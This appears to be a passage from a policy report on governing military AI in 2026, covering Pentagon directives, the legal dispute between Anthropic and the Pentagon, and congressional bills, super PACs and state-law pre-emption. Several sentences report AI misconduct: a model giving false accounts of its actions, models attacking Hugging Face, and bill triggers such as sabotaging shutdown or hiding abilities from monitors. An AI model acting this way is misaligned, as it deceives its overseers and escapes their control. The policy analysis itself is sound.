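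The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. Under them, the use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how a system works, and "governable" means that they can detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. Traceability is hard to achieve for frontier models because the companies that build them don't fully understand how they work.

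In June 2026 President Trump issued an order, NSPM-11, that requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

### The 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has changed its priorities. In the AI strategy it adopted on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He reasoned that military AI is a race and "speed wins".

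Several of Hegseth's orders follow from this. The forces should have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which on a plain reading could include parts of Directive 3000.09. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" clauses into its contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows. Defense One (2026) takes this to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

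There is a serious case for speed, because a tool that arrives after the battle saves nobody and an enemy will not wait for a perfect one. But Hegseth gave no method for weighing the risk of delay against the risk of deploying a flawed tool, and delay is much easier to measure. In the published part of the strategy, he asked for figures on speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions, but not on accidents or near misses. In Feaver's terms, he told his agents what he would monitor. The 30-day target is worrying for the same reason. OpenAI's own testers caught GPT-6.1 Astra giving false accounts of its actions, and a customer in a hurry might well have missed it.

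Fear of rivals also pushes militaries towards giving AI more autonomy. The Congressional Research Service reports that military leaders have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In its April 2026 revision of its doctrine on choosing targets, the Pentagon foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage saying that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The drafters also acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but did not supply any. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

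Some parts of the department are still cautious. Since September, a person has had to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But that month Hegseth also ordered lawyers to finish reviews of anti-drone weapons within ten days of getting the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that an official who rejects a request for such equipment must sign an explanation.

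### The British rules

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, sets out principles similar to the American ones: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The ministry went further than the Pentagon in one respect by ruling out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the practical difference may be small. In 2024 the ministry added more detailed internal instructions, which require each part of the organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

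Britain also has a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are lawful, under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. But Britain's AI principles are also ministry policy, and Parliament has not made them law. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has one. The ministry also depends on American suppliers. It gets Anthropic's models mainly through the software company Palantir, Rosen notes, so a dispute in Washington can affect what British forces can use.

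### Who outside the ministry can check?

The Pentagon employs most of the people who check its compliance. The working group that supports reviews under Directive 3000.09, for instance, consists entirely of government employees and serving members of the armed forces. Insiders have access and security clearances, but their careers depend on the leaders whose priorities they check.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, gave a rare outside view in October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also reports that the division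 that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, so their answers were probably generous, if anything. The GAO can only recommend changes.

Congress has stronger tools, though they give it much more say over money and organisation than over how a given weapon picks its targets. In September Hegseth ordered his staff to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can create the command on his own and tell Congress afterwards, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Legislators may well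 refuse, as support in Congress looked doubtful by December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The public can see very little of the military's rules, so voters cannot hold the government to them. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the newest public version dates from 2018, and people know about the April changes only because Bloomberg obtained the text.

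Suppliers used to provide another check, since their usage policies could forbid some military uses and they could withdraw a model. Trump's June order, NSPM-11, weakens that check. No company may disable or alter an AI system that the forces depend on without prior approval, as the White House explains in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Commanders have good reason to want that guarantee in battle, but it could also delay a company trying to fix a dangerous fault. The order bars unlawful surveillance of Americans, but EPIC, a privacy group, calls its language on civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purposes" wording and reportedly negotiated some safeguards. Neither side has released the contract, and Rosen points out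 that Congress did not oversee the negotiations.

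## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settle?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and won in California but lost in Washington. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

### From contract to ultimatum

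American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at first officials saw no security risk in those limits. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

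The two limits existed only in the contract. National-security users have their own version of the model, Claude Gov. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, and by January its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

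Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could have been sincere, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

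Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to seize a veto over military operations, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

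The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo on the risk that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had asked for a role in approving operations and was attacking the Pentagon in the press, and because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

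### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its "any lawful purposes" deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to The Information, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the deal's reported "safety layer" was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling people was lies.

Amodei had an obvious reason to disparage a rival, and outsiders cannot check his claim while the contract remains secret. A technical safeguard could block a use that a contract only forbids, so OpenAI's terms may be stronger than Anthropic's or much weaker. But the deal confirmed to the Pentagon that it could get a frontier model from another company, as Hegseth had told Amodei.

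### One designation under two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the newer law can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. On 9 March, Anthropic filed that petition and also sued in California over the older law.

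| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
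| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated | The government did not retaliate |

The government had barely used these powers before. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) found only one earlier order under the 2018 Act, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) calls the designation under the older law unprecedented.

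### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop hostile actors from tampering with military systems in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. Courts owe the government deference on national security, but Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

The government's account of the danger had also changed. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic produced evidence that it has no access to installed models. Government lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model,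 so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic.

The Pentagon had skipped important safeguards too. Before a designation, the defence secretary must consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters in which he discussed no such measures. The Pentagon's own regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael did it instead, although he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic and so had an interest in finding the company dangerous.

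The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's complaint about the press was direct evidence of this, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating after the designation, as Michael did, or discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, as the White House did in April.

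Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to answer the charges before acting. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin found that it had not shown that Trump lacked the constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as long as it did so lawfully.

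### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic had argued that Congress meant hostile acts, since "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas read the word neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Because the supplier's motive does not matter on that reading, Katsas could uphold the designation while accepting, as National Law Review notes, that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part.

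Katsas also had to explain why this kind of manipulation endangered the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports two of his reasons. Restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage".

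The fear is reasonable in general, because a missile-defence system that refuses to fire endangers the people under attack even if its manufacturer acted in good faith. But the evidence in the California case gives the fear little support. The government's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were promises by the customer, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on installed models. Anthropic could have trained a stricter version later, but the Pentagon would have tested it first.

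The ruling also reaches far beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both remarks apply to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. National Law Review warns that the government could now designate a software firm simply because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

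The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion on free speech from similar facts. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, noting that it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin had treated the later negotiations as a sign that the security fears were a pretext. Michael listed both the contract and the press in his memo, so each judge could cite it as support. They disagreed about whether the Pentagon would have gone as far as it did if Anthropic had kept quiet.

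The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. It approved of a "clean break" because checking every system that used Claude would have been slow and expensive. It doubted that the designation had done much harm to the company's reputation, given that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to cover only deceptive or subversive acts like those listed before it. She argued that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith, only because officials disliked the restriction. Such a contractor, she wrote, would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress meant this when it passed the 2018 Act.

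Her reading fits the law's purpose better. Congress had foreign sabotage in mind, and a word at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words before it. Katsas's reading is simpler to apply, because it takes the word as it stands and doesn't require a court to judge a supplier's motives.

### What the courts left open

The Pentagon can now keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on commercial dealings. The line between the two is hard to draw in practice. National Law Review asks whether a contractor may still run its personnel department with a tool that uses Claude, and expects that some firms will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. That would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down, even without an official order.

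Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and the appeals court for California paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with a reading of the law that could cover most software suppliers.

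In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March, Lin described the dispute as part of an important public debate. She contrasted Anthropic's view that Claude was not ready for these uses with the Pentagon's view that it alone must decide what its AI tools can safely do. No judge has resolved that debate. The D.C. Circuit came closest when it held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, but it was reviewing his decision to exclude a supplier. It did not rule that autonomous weapons based on Claude would be safe, or that large-scale AI surveillance of Americans would be legal.

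Hegseth also never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts never had to decide whether the government can force a company to hand over a model without its restrictions. That question may matter more in the long run than whether the government can refuse to buy a model.

### Who should limit military use?

Hegseth and Michael hold that limits on the armed forces should come from elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Rozenshtein thinks the designation went much too far, but he agrees with much of this. He says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then choose the jet's missions. A future president might want to drop a supplier that refused to let its AI help with asylum claims or civil rights enforcement. People who support Anthropic's limits would probably object to such refusals.

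Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, an officer under attack might have had to wait for an executive's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer to grant exceptions gives a supplier some say in an emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

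Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. An executive had apparently questioned one use of Claude in a conversation with another supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The elected government's right to choose its tools is a good reason to end the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason for a penalty that also covers contractors. The government argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not have removed Claude from subcontractors' work, but Michael had not mentioned this in his memo, and Lin thought existing rules could deal with the problem.

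Some retired officers sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a group of retired senior officers and former civilian heads of the armed services among those who filed briefs for the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support, in a personal capacity.

Amodei defended a supplier's right to refuse by telling Michael that Claude could not yet be relied on for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous, and that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail. This argument from expertise is strong, because engineers who know that a product is unfit for a job should say so, and a customer is unwise to overrule them without evidence of its own. It is also temporary, because a later model might be reliable enough.

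His other reason was about democracy. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He may well be right, and Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" now covers far more than it did when officials could not watch millions of people at once. But an AI company has no special authority over how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Rozenshtein notes that analysts might need AI to find real threats in public information, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes save civilians and soldiers. If Anthropic disagrees, it can decline to take part, as most businesses can, but it then loses the customer.

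A refusal also does little to protect the public if another supplier accepts the work, as OpenAI did. It might still slow the government down or draw attention to the issue. Far fewer people would have heard of the "all lawful uses" clause if Anthropic had not refused. That attention depends on companies being able to speak about their disputes with the government, so the two courts' disagreement over retaliation matters even to people who think Anthropic's limits were wrong.

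Rozenshtein thinks it was a mistake to let a defence secretary and a chief executive bargain over the rules at all. He wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and how much the public should learn about their use. Congress already does similar things for weapons and intelligence gathering. He argues that only a statute would bind the next supplier and the next president as well as the present ones. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the lawsuit, but his proposal doesn't favour the company. Congress could vote to allow exactly the uses that Anthropic refused, and the company would then have to accept them or stop selling to the military.

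## Can legislatures decide well and in time?

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, three advocacy groups asked Congress to intervene. According to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, they wanted committees to question Hegseth, request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and demand regular reports on AI in classified systems. They wrote that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, because that "is Congress's job." Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, agreed that Congress needed to pass binding rules. The House Armed Services Committee was following the dispute but had taken no position.

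Few people doubt that Congress has the right to make such rules, but critics question whether it can make them before the technology changes and whether its members know enough. They also worry that the companies will end up writing the rules for Congress.

### The case for legislatures

Voters can remove legislators, and in November 2026 they removed many. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But Wiblin ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, and the poll asked about AI and data centres together. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. The new Congress therefore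 has strong input legitimacy to act on AI, though some of its voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about models escaping their developers.

Legislatures also do much of their work in public. Anyone can read a bill and campaign to change it, whereas OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is still secret.

A statute binds later presidents until Congress repeals it, while a president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order in January 2025. But a statute's mistakes also last. In the Anthropic cases, judges had to apply two purchasing laws that Congress had written before anyone sold a model like Claude. Congress can reduce this problem by giving a law an end date or, as it did in 1946, by stating in the law that it will need revision.

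Congress also controls what agencies can spend, and its committees can demand records in return. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Mast was overseeing the administration of a president from his own party, which people often say Congress no longer does.

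### Are legislatures too slow?

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments added them during the negotiations. The EU then phased in the Act's requirements over several years, and in July 2026 it postponed those for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

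| Law | Proposed | Signed | Duties apply | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months (5 years 3 months to fines) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months |
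| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The delay came mainly from the standards bodies, not Parliament. They had not finished the technical standards that the Act relies on to explain how a company can comply. The EU could have enforced the duties without them, but companies would have had to guess what the law required.

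The American states were much faster, partly because they attempted less. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It does not require a licence or set a limit on risk. It was also California's second attempt, because the governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, the state took 23 months, and even a year is a long time in frontier AI.

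Congress has passed no comparable law, though some members want to grant emergency powers in advance. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after certain incidents, such as when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to disable a single ability. A company that ignored an emergency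 order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies would do only the legal minimum. His doubt about timing has some merit. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent had attacked it, so an official with a kill switch would not have known which company to call. The power would have helped only against further attacks, unless developers also had a duty to report escapes at once.

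The bill may have a second gap. As Anadolu Agency describes it, its duties apply to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. One of the models in the attack was unreleased, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered it. The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, handles this better because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require incident reports and independent audits.

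Legislatures can move fast after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. Many members later regretted how little time they had spent on it. Wiblin thinks another AI incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could produce a similar rush, and that most of the legislators would know little about AI. He therefore wants supporters of regulation to draft good bills now.

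### Do legislators know enough?

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it founded in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It employed about 140 permanent staff and published roughly 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending began with Congress itself and ended the office's funding of about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies did similar work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it by funding it again.

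Other bodies have filled part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team. In its survey of Pentagon AI projects, the GAO found problems that the department had not publicised. But a House member can employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject, and outside organisations, some with EA funding, pay for several of the technical fellows in congressional offices.

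A few members have relevant training, including Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions. According to Lau and colleagues, it would use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what had happened. That is better than relying on news reports, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer, and the contact with the most information may be a company under suspicion. A select committee could have real powers and its own staff, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

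Legislators don't need to know how to test a model, as long as they can say what they want from the test and choose a competent body to run it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI, and legislators used the group's 2025 report when they wrote SB 53.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to leave the details of a law to federal agencies. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The court abandoned this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. They can consider the agency's interpretation, but they don't have to accept it.

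For AI, this makes vague laws riskier. If Congress only told an agency to prevent "dangerous" models, a company could ask a judge with no technical training to decide what "dangerous" meant. The court still lets Congress keep experts in charge by expressly giving an agency discretion, such as the power to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). As methods improve, developers will likely need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold could soon miss dangerous models. Congress could solve this by expressly allowing an agency to change the threshold.

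In the EU, the Commission can alter the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, but either the European Parliament or the national governments can block the change within three months. The US Congress cannot give itself a similar power, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait before acting on it, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Otherwise, Congress depends on hearings, audits, budgets and the Senate's power to reject the president's nominees.

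The more discretion Congress gives an agency, the more the outcome depends on the president who appoints its leaders.

### Can AI money buy a legislature?

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic gave an associated nonprofit millions more on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition may make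 little difference if the gift frees other donations for campaigning.

Leading the Future announced early in 2026 that it had raised more than $125 million, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show less. It reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). For January to March 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $25.2 million, spending of $13.4 million and $51.1 million in hand. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after sending $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. Citation Needed's tracker, which is based on FEC records, puts the whole network's receipts at $80.8 million. Both networks also include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors,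 so the filed totals are a minimum.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count reported by Stan. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan gives higher figures, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, although Brockman opposed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

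Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost.

Nearly all Republican money did badly in 2026, so the AI networks' results don't show that their spending backfired. Only 3% of the $345.1 million that SLF PAC, a Republican group, spent in decided general-election races went to the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). Outside groups of all kinds spent $3.2 billion in those races, far more than the AI networks did. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but gave mainly to Republican causes, donated $486 million, and two of the 40 candidates he backed with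 at least $100,000 won (The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026)).

Election results are also a poor test of capture. Sledge explains that the AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted regulation and reward potential allies in both parties. A group using that method doesn't need to win most races if other politicians notice what happened to Bores. It may also spend money on a candidate in a safe seat because the winner will remember the help.

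Voters often cannot tell that an advertisement comes from the AI industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received a combined $2.8 million in support from AI-linked groups. The groups had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, and their advertisements did not mention AI. A Campaign Legal Center complaint alleges that Leading the Future's two arms sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, hiding who received it (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If so, voters had little chance to hold anyone accountable for the spending, whether or not it worked.

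Competition between the networks gives legislators some protection, because one who supports regulation can now expect help as well as attacks. But people who own or work for AI companies provide much of the money on both sides. Residents who oppose a data centre, or workers who fear for their jobs, have no comparable fund.

### The fight over state laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many companies would prefer one federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Some would settle for a federal ban on state AI laws, even if no federal rules replaced them.

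In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. By November, Republican leaders were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They had not succeeded when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". The order could affect California most, because the state had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

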